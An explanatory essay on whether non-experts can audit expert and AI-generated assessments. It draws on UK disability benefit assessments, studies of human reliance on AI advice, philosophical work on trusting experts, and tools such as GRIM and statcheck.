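# Can non-experts audit expert and AI-generated assessments?

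## What would count as a meaningful audit by a non-expert?

A non-expert audit is a check of specialist work by someone who could not reliably have done it. For example, hospital clerks screen medical records, judges decide which scientific testimony a court will hear, and officials approve software-generated risk scores. One of the clearest cases comes from Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit.

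A person who claims PIP describes how a long-term condition affects daily life. A nurse, physiotherapist, doctor or other health professional then assesses the claim and writes a report for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Under DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 1*, the report covers twelve activities, such as preparing food, washing and moving around. For each activity, the health professional picks a "descriptor", a standard statement of how much difficulty the claimant has, with a score attached. Eight points on the daily living or the mobility component earn the standard rate for that component, and twelve earn the enhanced rate. A DWP official called a case manager then checks whether the evidence supports the descriptors and decides the award.

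The case manager can follow the recommended descriptors, choose different ones, or go back with a question. DWP says good reasons for a question include needing help with medical terms, the significance of a drug or the findings of an examination. DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 3* lists seven criteria for a report that is fit for purpose: it should be fair and impartial, legible and concise, in line with the law, comprehensive about the medical issues and any contradictions in the evidence, free of jargon, clearly presented, and complete. DWP may return a report that fails them. A careful reader can apply most of these criteria without having studied medicine, but none of them covers whether the medical opinion is correct. Separate quality auditors, who should be approved health professionals, judge that and grade the advice as clinically probable, possible or improbable.

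### Auditing and giving a second opinion

The health professional's report is an *assessment*, a judgement on a case that calls for specialist knowledge. Diagnoses, legal opinions, risk scores and AI-written evaluations are also assessments. The case manager is a *non-expert reviewer*, someone who checks an assessment they could not reliably have produced. The term covers laypeople and professionals trained in another field, such as a judge reading a toxicologist's report. An *audit* is a check of an existing assessment for error. The case manager makes an *override* by replacing a recommended descriptor with a different one, and an *escalation* by passing a doubtful point to someone with more expertise instead of settling it alone.

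Someone giving a second opinion makes a fresh assessment from the patient or the file, preferably without having seen the first, whereas an auditor starts from the existing assessment. Non-expert reviewers by definition cannot make a reliable fresh assessment, so they have to rely on what they can see in the report and the evidence beside it. In an example from DWP, a report finds only minor restriction of the legs but elsewhere gives the opinion that the claimant cannot manage stairs because of painful knees. Any attentive reader could catch this inconsistency, but which statement is wrong is a medical question, so a case manager can notice the fault without being able to correct it.

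Some evidence suggests that the two procedures also behave differently in practice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared them across ten datasets in which an AI system was right 77% of the time. In one arrangement, people made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. In the other, a person and the AI judged the case independently, and a second person broke any tie. When the AI was right, the independent arrangement produced the right answer 10.4 percentage points more often. People seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them, whereas the tiebreakers tended to side with it. This is a reason to get independent opinions where people capable of giving them are available, though it does not help the case manager much.

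### Counting what a reviewer does

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 assessments, of which 900 are sound and 100 faulty, and either accepts or overrides each one. Suppose also, for now, that overriding a faulty assessment always replaces it with the right answer.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty assessments | 50 (corrected) | 50 (missed) | 100 |
| Sound assessments | 45 (spoiled) | 855 (kept) | 900 |

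The reviewer's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty assessments that the reviewer flags, here 50 out of 100, or 50%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound assessments that the reviewer flags or overrides, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Medical researchers score diagnostic tests in nearly the same way. They compare a test's results with a reference standard and report sensitivity and specificity, as *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains. Specificity is the share of sound cases that the test leaves alone, or one minus the false-alarm rate. For the same two failures in research on AI advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice.

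Identifying the 100 faulty assessments requires a *reference standard*, the verdict against which a reviewer is scored. It usually comes from experts, and it can be wrong. PIP has at least two possible standards. One is independent audit, which DWP reported in 2021 had found over 90% of reports acceptable, counting PIP together with another benefit assessment. The other is the verdict of appeal tribunals. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) notes that in 32% of successful PIP appeals in 2019/20, the main reason was that the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. JUSTICE takes this as a sign that the first decision-makers do not question the evidence properly. That may be right, but the same result would be expected if two competent bodies sometimes read the same file differently. A case manager's measured sensitivity would depend on which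 body's verdicts were used.

The last quantity is the *deference baseline*, the accuracy an institution would get by accepting every assessment without review. In the table, it is 90%. After review, 905 of 1,000 answers are right (855 kept and 50 corrected), so review raises accuracy by half a percentage point. Reporting only the 90.5% would credit the reviewer with accuracy that came mostly from the assessor.

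This mistake is easy to make in experiments with AI advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies, people did better with AI than without it mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were. They could have got the same improvement by always following the advice, so it is unclear why a human was involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, in nearly all of which the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combination outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). It did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23, and by 0.54 when the AI was the better one.

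In one of the experiments they discuss, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. The predictions improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but people would have done four points better by always deferring to the AI. Such results may be somewhat too pessimistic, because participants in these experiments rarely get to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the same studies and found that most did not tell participants how their decisions had turned out. Those that did showed tentatively better results, though this is a comparison between studies and not a test of feedback itself.

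### When overriding helps

The condition for a gain takes three quantities. Let *a* be the probability that the assessor is right, *s* the share of faulty assessments that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of sound assessments that the reviewer spoils. Right answers after review come from two places: sound assessments that the reviewer leaves alone, which make up *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases, and faulty ones that the reviewer puts right, which make up (1 − *a*)*s*. So

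accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*s*.

Subtract the deference baseline, which is simply *a*, and what remains is (1 − *a*)*s* − *af*. Overriding therefore helps only if

(1 − *a*)*s* > *af*.

For the reviewer in the table, *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5. If *f* = 0.05, accuracy after review is 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905, slightly above the 0.9 without review. If *f* = 0.06, it is 0.846 + 0.05 = 0.896, slightly below. One more false alarm per hundred sound assessments is enough to make the review reduce accuracy, because sound assessments outnumber faulty ones nine to one.

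The margin for false alarms narrows quickly as the assessor improves. At *a* = 0.99, only ten in a thousand assessments are faulty, so a reviewer who corrects half of them improves accuracy only if they spoil fewer than five of the 990 sound ones. Even a reviewer who corrected every error would have to keep false alarms to about 1%. If the reviewer from the table, with *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, reviewed this assessor's work, accuracy would fall from 0.99 to 0.9455. These figures assume that *s* and *f* stay the same when the assessor changes, which is probably optimistic, because a very good assessor's remaining errors are likely to be harder to see.

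The table also assumed that every fault the reviewer catches gets a correct repair. When there are more than two possible answers, some repairs may be wrong, and *s* then falls below sensitivity. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) accounts for this. It studies AI models answering competition-mathematics questions, with no human reviewers, but the same accounting applies here. It calls a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. The change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. An override that replaces one wrong answer with another counts as neither, as when a case manager rightly distrusts a descriptor but picks another wrong one from the list.

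Overriding only when very sure can make a reviewer's overrides better, or it can just make them rarer. Ma and Zhang tested a version of this rule by letting a new answer replace the old one only when enough of eight additional attempts agreed on it. When the attempts were executed computer programs, raising the requirement from five to six eliminated regressions, which had been 0.67 per 100 cases, and lowered rescues only slightly, from 2.81 to 2.59. When the attempts came from a more accurate second model, raising the requirement from five to eight cut rescues from 9.04 per 100 cases to 0.52.

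Human reviewers can miss even a lenient target. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. At that level of accuracy, a reviewer can spoil sound answers at up to a third of the rate at which they correct faulty ones without reducing overall accuracy. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more often, although agreement was no sign that the advice was right, and the extra detail did not make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants in the treatment group replaced recommendations that they knew to be 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right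 about a quarter of the time. This raised *f*, the rate at which reviewers spoil sound answers. The opposite failure, accepting a machine's output and neglecting the evidence against it, is called automation bias, and it lowers *s*, the rate at which they correct faulty ones.

PIP case managers seem unlikely to be overriding assessors too often. Benefits and Work's *DWP's own figures prove PIP decision making is a sham*, an article on a campaigning website, quotes a DWP disclosure for February 2023 to January 2024. Decision-makers did not follow all the recommended descriptors in 22,000 cases, against a total of 679,000 assessment decisions, or 3.2%. A good reviewer would also rarely override good reports, so the figure does not prove the charge in the title. But even if every departure was a correction, overriding raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points. If one report in ten was faulty,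 at least two thirds of the faulty reports went through without an override. One in ten is a loose guess from the audit figure, and an "acceptable" report is not necessarily a correct one. The count may also leave out reports that assessors amended after a case manager sent them back.

### Errors that matter, expert time, and other aims

Accuracy is too crude a measure for PIP because it counts all errors equally. DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) gives the standard daily living rate as £76.70 a week. A one-point mistake that lowers a claimant's score from eight to seven loses them the whole sum, while one that lowers it from five to four doesn't change the award. Quality auditors make a similar distinction when they grade a highly unlikely descriptor "unacceptable" if it would lead to a wrong award, but only call for an amendment if it would not. The inequality can include these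 differences. If correcting an error has benefit *b* and spoiling a sound answer does harm *c*, overriding is worthwhile when (1 − *a*)*sb* > *afc*. A reviewer who raises many false alarms can then be worth having, provided that the errors they catch are serious ones. A reviewer who catches only spelling mistakes and missing signatures may have excellent sensitivity and still be of little use.

Auditing also takes expert time. An institution could send every assessment to a second expert, which would catch whatever experts can catch but take the most expert time and leave the non-expert nothing to do. Escalating only some assessments falls between this and accepting everything. A false alarm that goes to a competent expert mostly wastes time and does not spoil the answer, but the lost time still matters. *Early process evaluation of new claims*, on PIP's first period, found that the quality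 of reports varied and that claims were delayed when case managers had to ask for clarification or correction.

Anyone who claims that non-experts can audit experts therefore has to show whether the review works better than accepting everything, whether it finds the errors that matter, and how much expert time it uses compared with sending everything to an expert.

A review can fail on all three and still have a purpose, because correction is not the only reason to put a person in the process. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law article on people in automated decision systems, lists justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles separately from the corrective one. PIP includes some of these roles. The health professional must not advise on entitlement, because that decision belongs to the case manager. A claimant who disagrees can ask for a different case manager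 to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. Someone in the department is accountable for the award whether or not they changed a descriptor.

Deterrence, by contrast, raises *a*. Assessment providers redo unfit reports at their own expense, which gives them a reason to write better ones from the start. Comparing reports before and after review would miss this improvement. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied a US Medicare programme that monitored for unnecessary health spending and found that each dollar spent on monitoring saved the government $24–29, mostly by deterring future care rather than reclaiming past payments. She found no evidence of harm to the health of the marginal patient. Her result concerns monitoring in general and does not show that review by non-experts would have the same effect. Non-experts would presumably deter no one if they were known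 to accept every report.

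## Can anyone judge an expert's claim without sharing the expertise?

A case manager who doubts a physiotherapist's opinion about a claimant's knees could try to check the reasons behind it. But following those reasons takes some knowledge of physiotherapy, and someone with that knowledge would hardly have needed the opinion. Anyone who consults an expert lacks, to some degree, the knowledge needed to check the answer.

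The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers from 1985 and 1991 that laypeople usually lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion, so their reliance on the expert is, in his word, "blind". On his view, a patient can still come to know that she has a thyroid disorder because her doctor says so, even though she has no good reasons of her own for accepting it. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) spells out the implication that people who trust the right experts gain knowledge but were lucky to trust the right ones.

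Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that Hardwig had neglected a second kind of reason. A layperson may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to think that those reasons are good. Goldman gives the example of a juror who did not see a crime but can learn from other people whether each of two eyewitnesses was there, and from a test whether each can see well. He asks whether a layperson can assess specialists in a similar way. He considers two apparent experts who contradict each other in front of a layperson, or "novice", who cannot become an expert before having to decide.

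### What a novice can verify

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into two kinds. *Esoteric* statements belong to the expert's field, and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. *Exoteric* statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. In a report on a claimant's knees, "the claimant walked here from the bus station" would be exoteric, and "the swelling is consistent with early arthritis" would be esoteric. A medical dictionary can explain the unfamiliar words in some esoteric statements, but a novice who understands the sentence about swelling still can't tell whether it is true.

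Even a novice who could check every statement would still have to judge how strongly the statements support the conclusion and know what further facts could undermine it. A report might contain only true observations but omit the one examination that any physiotherapist would have wanted to see. Goldman therefore thinks that novices will struggle to justify believing a conclusion by working through the argument for it. He turns instead to five sources of evidence about the experts: the arguments they put to each other, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), interests and biases, and track records.

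### How the experts argue

Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to all of the other's evidence, while the other never answers hers. A novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct. But superior knowledge would explain the pattern, so Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably take it as an inconclusive sign that the first expert is the better one. He puts much less weight on speed and fluency, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

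A speaker can fake rebuttals almost as easily as fluency when the audience can't assess their content. Guerrero points out in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that a good coach would train an expert to respond confidently to every potential objection, including those the expert can't answer. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. The same worry arises when two AI advisers argue before a less informed judge.

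Even when nobody is being deceitful, the person with more expertise may also be the less skilled at arguing. Grundmann, in *Experts*, gives the example of the mathematician Ramanujan, who correctly solved many complex problems without having proofs. He would presumably have done badly in an exchange of rebuttals with a lesser mathematician who could produce proofs.

### Ten experts and one source

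The novice can also count how many other experts take each side. Agreement is often easy to observe, but its value as evidence depends on how the experts came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

He shows why with Bayes's rule, which measures evidence by how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the first expert's endorsement of it and *Y* the second's. The strength of the two endorsements together is

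P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

The first factor on the right is the strength of the first endorsement alone, and the second is what the second expert adds. If the second expert always copies the first, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so the factor is 1 and the second endorsement adds nothing. An expert who copies only 40% of the time, whether or not the first expert is right, also adds nothing, because 0.4 divided by 0.4 is 1.

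For example, suppose ten doctors write letters saying that a claimant has a certain condition. Before reading them, the case manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the claimant has it. A doctor who examines the claimant reports the condition 80% of the time if it is present and 20% of the time if it is absent, so one such letter raises the odds to four to one. How much the other nine letters add depends on how the doctors who wrote them reached their conclusions.

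| Letters | Odds that the condition is present | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor examined the claimant | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Ten letters, nine copied from the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Ten letters, nine by doctors who checked the first lightly | 10.3 to 1 | 91% |
| Two doctors examined the claimant independently | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Ten doctors examined the claimant independently | about a million to 1 | over 99.999% |

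In the third row, each of the nine doctors endorses the first diagnosis whenever it is right. If it is wrong, each independently has a one-in-ten chance of noticing. Each endorsement therefore multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is right by 1/0.9. All ten letters together are weaker evidence than two independent examinations.

Goldman says that a second expert can give a novice extra evidence without investigating the question from scratch. For example, the second expert might listen to the first one's reasons, think of objections that the first never considered, and find that they fail. The second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong.

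A case manager might spot copied wording in ten letters, but it is usually harder to tell whether experts formed their views independently. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field so often take their views from a common third party. For the same reason, he denies that the larger camp always deserves more trust. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

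Levy thinks this leaves the novice with a task that requires expertise. Scientists have to rely on one another's findings, and a biologist properly accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust. The healthy amount of reliance varies by field, and telling it from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field in question. People who reject the consensus on climate change can therefore concede that the consensus exists but dismiss it as groupthink, and a novice will struggle to show that they are wrong.

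### Credentials and interests

Degrees, licences and professional posts are easier to observe than independence. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because established experts grant them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. The novice must then decide whether to trust the body granting the credential, which raises the original problem again. US judges face a similar problem when they ask whether other scientists accept the method behind a witness's testimony.

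Guerrero describes several ways credentials mislead. Some institutions are shams, and some ratings go to anyone who pays. A person with a real qualification in one subject can present it as evidence of expertise in another subject that outsiders can't easily distinguish from the first. Professional bodies are often slow to expel members who fall short. In the public disputes that interest Levy, people on both sides have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, whom Levy names as an ally of the campaigners who spread doubt about climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

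A financial interest can be a clearer warning sign. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is large enough to justify reading company-sponsored reports more cautiously, but it doesn't show which reports were wrong, since companies may have sponsored research on drugs they already had reason to think would do well. If only one of two rival experts has a financial interest, and the novice knows of no other difference between them, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the other.

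Competing experts often both have a conflict of interest. Guerrero writes about "strategic expertise contexts", in which the expert and the layperson both know which of them is the expert, and their interests differ enough to give some reason for doubt. Dentists, mechanics and lawyers, for example, all recommend services that they sell. Their customers already know this, so disclosing it doesn't help them choose between two dentists. Experts may also be motivated by prestige and influence. When a whole field shares a bias, agreement within the field is no longer a safeguard.

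One remedy is to give the expert a stake in an outcome that anyone can see. Guerrero mentions that officials responsible for preparing a Chinese airline's computers for the year 2000 were on board an aeroplane as the new year began. This remedy works only where such an outcome exists and is the right one to reward. Tying executives' pay to share prices, for example, has led some to commit fraud to raise the price.

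### Track records

Goldman considers track records perhaps the novice's best source of evidence. Novices can use them, he argues, even though judging an expert's answer may take expertise when it is given, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who watches someone get such predictions right repeatedly can infer that the person knows something, without learning how the predictions work.

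A driver who cannot diagnose an engine can likewise tell whether it runs after a mechanic has repaired it. Usually only a few of the many possible repairs would work, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Non-experts can then extend their trust from proven experts to the people those experts train or vouch for.

The method tests reliability, which is slightly different from expertise. In one of Grundmann's examples, Max cannot do complex mathematics, but a friend who is a world-famous mathematician immediately answers all his questions, so Max's record would be nearly perfect. Grundmann denies that Max is an expert, but someone who only wanted the right answer could safely ask him as long as the friendship lasted.

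A more serious difficulty is that novices may not be able to answer the question they care about from the outcome they can see. Levy points out that a driver whose new brake pads work well learns that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find that out by comparing mechanics, the driver would need a large sample of other drivers assigned to mechanics at random. In some fields, even experts disagree about what happened. Levy cites research attributing at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, alongside evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions.

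The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes expertise on a novice's "cognitive mainland", which is close to the novice's understanding of the world, from expertise on a "cognitive island", which is far from it. Car repair is on the mainland for most drivers. A branch of pure mathematics is an island for nearly everyone, and a wrong theorem in that branch may never cause a failure that an outsider would notice.

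Goldman concludes that novices can sometimes have good reasons for trusting one expert over another, which is enough to answer Hardwig. But he accepts that the novice's situation is often daunting. Jurors, for instance, cannot look up the records of the witnesses they hear.

### A checklist for citizens

Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful. In 2011 she proposed criteria that she thought anyone with a high-school education and access to the web could use to assess scientists. The first is expertise, which she ranks from laypeople, through scientists from other fields and active researchers in the field, up to the field's leaders. The second is honesty, which plagiarism, fabricated data, misleading quotation and conflicts of interest call into question. The third is what she calls epistemic responsibility, which experts show by submitting to peer review, sharing their data and answering objections.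 The last is consensus among trustworthy experts, which a layperson can look for in surveys, literature reviews and statements by scientific academies. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms and then to accept it, even if a few scientists dissent.

Anderson illustrates the third criterion with an exchange about evolution. A denialist says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denialist repeats the original sentence. Anyone can see that this is not an answer. But Anderson adds that if the denialist had said that two of the animals were reptiles, a layperson would have recognised the form of a rational reply without knowing whether it was true. Laypeople can therefore use her test to identify people who don't respond to the evidence,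 but not those who respond with a plausible falsehood.

Johnny Brennan replied in 2020 that novices with wrong opinions need Anderson's criteria the most and are the least likely to use them correctly. They lack some of the knowledge needed to apply the criteria, and cognitive biases make them resist correction. Someone convinced that a vaccine is dangerous, for example, may check a dissenting doctor's qualifications, find them excellent and stop there, but investigate every supporter of the vaccine for links to drug companies. Brennan suggests that novices should also assess their own reliability as they assess that of experts. He is only cautiously optimistic about this, which seems right, because these novices would have to be unusually willing to doubt themselves.

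Even a fair-minded novice can have trouble telling whether a scientist is speaking within his field. Brennan regards William Happer, a physicist who denies that human activity is changing the climate, as speaking outside his, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy thinks the problem is worse than Brennan allows, because climate science draws on physics and Happer's being a physicist therefore doesn't settle whether he is an outsider.

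### Should novices stop trying?

Levy concludes that philosophers should give up trying to solve the novice's problem. He compares novices with experts who pass judgement outside their own fields, which is known as epistemic trespassing. Other people rightly discount such judgements. If a trained scientist is unreliable in a neighbouring field, a novice is unlikely to do better at deciding which side of a scientific dispute has the better experts. In a lasting dispute, using any of Goldman's sources well takes knowledge of the science, even though each seems to avoid the need for it.

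Levy accepts that people use these cues, but claims they use them to extend trust they already have. A reader of the *New York Times* and a viewer of Fox News both notice the caption giving an expert's position and institution, and both respond sensibly to it. They end up believing different things because they started by trusting different sources, and checking more credentials won't fix a bad starting point.

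Levy would rather change the environment in which people decide whom to trust. As towns grew and trade became more anonymous, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, so they came to rely on government rules, trade associations and stock exchanges instead. Levy wants similar institutions for information, so that reliable news reaches more people and genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans. He admits that this would be hard to do without giving someone too much power.

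Guerrero proposes a public database of experts that lists their credentials, past successes and any record of dishonesty. Courts and journalists could draw experts from it at random instead of choosing the ones who suit them, and could ask a hundred at once to see how opinion divides. Someone would have to pay for the database and keep it trustworthy, and it would not expose a bias that the whole field shares.

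Levy's argument is strong for the disputes he has in mind, but these are the cases in which the cues have already failed. He says that if track records could settle a dispute, they would usually have done so by now. Climate science also attracts people who work hard at imitating expertise, which a routine report on a claimant's knees seldom does. For such a report, a missing licence or an obvious conflict of interest may be quite informative.

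### Does expert authority depend on the public?

Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik argued in 2025 that nobody has expert authority on matters affecting the public's interests unless the public trusts them as an expert. Watson (2025) describes and rejects their argument in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*. Their main example is the COVID-19 vaccine for children aged 12 to 15. The UK's vaccination committee advised against it because of uncertainty about safety, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it. Giubilini and his colleagues say that expert majorities can form for bad reasons, so we cannot determine who has authority by counting experts. They want experts to earn trust through humility, honesty and transparency, which includes admitting uncertainty and disagreement.

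Watson objects that a consensus formed over years of training, independent review and criticism is worth much more than a majority vote. He also denies that public approval adds anything to it. If past writers who blamed disease on "bad air" came across as humbler and more honest than germ theorists, readers would still have no reason to believe them. Transparency can also backfire. When emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia became public, many people mistook normal scientific behaviour for misconduct. As Watson acknowledges, this was not the kind of transparency Giubilini and his colleagues meant, so the episode is only weak evidence against their proposal.

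Watson's example of the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation that reached the end of its life in 1995, bears more directly on lay judgement. Experts favoured sinking it. Environmental groups, with some academic support, objected, and Shell cut it up on land. A later analysis that all parties accepted found that sinking it would have been better for the environment. This is a single case that Watson chose to make his point, but it shows the public overruling experts on a question where both sides wanted the same thing.

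Part of this disagreement is about the word "authority". Watson uses it to mean being in a better position to know, whether or not one is believed. Giubilini and his colleagues also consider whether people have reason to act on the advice. Neither view gives a novice a dependable way to tell which expert is right, and Watson says that any marker of trustworthiness can be faked. He suggests forming relationships with experts in neighbouring fields and using those relationships to adjust one's trust, much as members of a hospital team rely on one another and on checks that none of them could carry out alone. Someone without such a relationship may have to suspend judgement, but a case manager who has to decide an award cannot do that for long.

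Watson also distinguishes two disagreements in the vaccine case. The British committee and the American agency disagreed about the vaccine's medical risks and benefits. The UK government then authorised the vaccine despite the committee's advice, citing wider considerations such as disruption to schooling, so the government and the committee were partly answering different questions. An attentive layperson could notice that without knowing immunology.

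### Choosing an expert and finding a fault

Most of this debate is about whom to believe. Guerrero separates four questions a layperson might need to answer: whether someone is an expert, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they are sincere, and whether a particular piece of their testimony is likely to be reliable. The answers can differ, because a sincere expert with an excellent record can still write a bad report. An auditor is mainly concerned with the last question, and often with only part of it, whether the document contains a fault.

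Finding a fault in an expert's argument can be easier than choosing between experts. A novice who accepts an argument on its merits has to be satisfied with every step, including those only an expert can check, but needs only one bad step to object, and that may be one a novice can check. Suppose two physiotherapists disagree about how far a claimant can walk, and have equal qualifications, good records and no stake in the outcome. Goldman's five sources are unlikely to help the case manager decide which of them to believe. But if one report describes the left knee throughout and the claim concerns the right, the case manager can see that something is wrong and send the report back. The mistake wouldn't show that the other physiotherapist is right about the distance.

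## Which errors can be found without specialist knowledge?

A case manager without medical training can spot a report that names the wrong knee by comparing it with the claim form in the same file. Finding other errors takes a calculator, a copy of the rules or years of practice. The table sorts errors by what the reviewer needs to find them.

| Error | Medical example | Legal example | What the reviewer needs |
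|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step or document | The file for an operation contains no consent form | A witness statement has no signature | A list of what should be there |
| Internal contradiction | A letter gives the patient's age as 54 on one page and 45 on the next | An opinion gives two dates for the same contract | Careful reading |
| Arithmetic | A child weighing 20 kg should get 5 mg per kg, but the chart shows 1,000 mg | The items in a damages claim don't add up to the total | A calculator |
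| Mismatch with a source | A discharge letter lists a drug that isn't on the ward's chart | A brief quotes a sentence that isn't in the judgment | Access to the source |
| Breach of a written rule | A hospital requires two signatures for a drug, and the chart has one | A lawyer files an appeal two days after the deadline | The rule and the facts |
| Wrong specialist judgement | A radiologist takes a tumour for a harmless cyst | A lawyer misjudges how far an earlier decision applies | Training in the field |
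| Omission that only a specialist would notice | A doctor doesn't order a test that the symptoms call for | An opinion leaves out an obvious defence | Training in the field, and the thought that something is absent |

A reviewer without specialist knowledge can find missing documents, contradictions, wrong sums, mismatched sources and broken rules by comparing the assessment with something else on paper. These checks of form don't reveal a wrong judgement, because the reviewer would have to compare it with the answer a competent specialist would have given, and doesn't have that answer.

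Applying a written rule can still take specialist knowledge. Anyone can apply a 28-day deadline, but it may take a lawyer to say whether someone has broken a duty to act "within a reasonable time". Experts can also write rules that non-experts can apply. Once a doctor has written down that a certain symptom calls for a certain test, a clerk can check the record for that test. Hospital clerks can use written yes-or-no checks like this, called *explicit criteria*, to screen records before a doctor sees them.

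### Numbers that can't be right

A reviewer can sometimes show that a published number is wrong without seeing the data behind it. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test (for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") to find impossible averages in psychology papers. Suppose 25 people rate their pain in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper gives the mean as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 25. A total of 86 gives 3.44, and 87 gives 3.48. No total gives 3.47, so something in the paper is wrong.

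To run the test, the reviewer multiplies the mean by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by the number of people. If the answer doesn't round to the published mean, that mean is impossible. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a mean with random decimals has a 75% chance of failing. With 80 people, the chance falls to 20%. With 100 or more, every mean to two decimal places is possible, so the test can't detect anything.

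Passing the test is weak evidence that a mean is right. If the true mean was 3.48 and the author typed 3.44, the paper would pass. Failing the test doesn't show what went wrong. If six of the 25 people had skipped the question, the other 19 could have had a total of 66, which gives a correct mean of 3.47. The fault would be that the paper didn't mention the missing answers. The sensible response to a failure is therefore to ask the author.

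The program statcheck, by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, does a similar job for *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. Psychologists normally report it with a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, from which it can be recalculated. *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators* (2024) explains that statcheck finds results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculates each *p*-value and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding.

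Suppose a paper reports "*t*(28) = 2.20, *p* = .01". A *t* of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a *p*-value of about 0.036, so the printed value is wrong, but the result is significant either way. If the paper reports "*t*(28) = 1.80, *p* = .04", the recalculated value is about 0.083, and the result is no longer significant. The program statcheck puts such cases in a separate, more serious class. In 2016, Nuijten and colleagues ran it on more than 250,000 *p*-values from eight psychology journals. About half of the papers with significance tests had at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and about one in eight had an inconsistency that may have changed whether a result was significant.

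Critics dispute how many of these flags were real errors. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, checked the program's report on one of his own papers, which had 98 significance tests. The program read 86 of them and raised 18 flags, of which he counted four as hits and 14 as false alarms. The paper contained five real mistakes, so the program's sensitivity was 80% and its false-alarm rate was 15% (14 of 93 sound results). The report was much more useful as a list of 18 places to look than as a set of corrections, because replacing every flagged *p*-value with the recalculated one would have corrected four results at most and spoiled 14.

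The false alarms arose because psychologists who measure the same people several times often apply a correction that changes the *p*-value, but print the original degrees of freedom beside it. Statcheck recalculates from the printed numbers and finds a mismatch, where a statistician would recognise the correction. Nuijten confirmed to Schmidt that the program can't handle corrected *p*-values. The 0.083 in the example above could also be a false alarm. If the researchers had run a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, the *p*-value would be half as large, and the printed .04 would be right. Schmidt's figures don't show how often statcheck is wrong in general, because they come from a single paper and, by his own account, the flags had made him angry. A later critique, *statcheck is flawed by design* (2024), denies in its full title that the program is even a valid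 spell checker for statistics.

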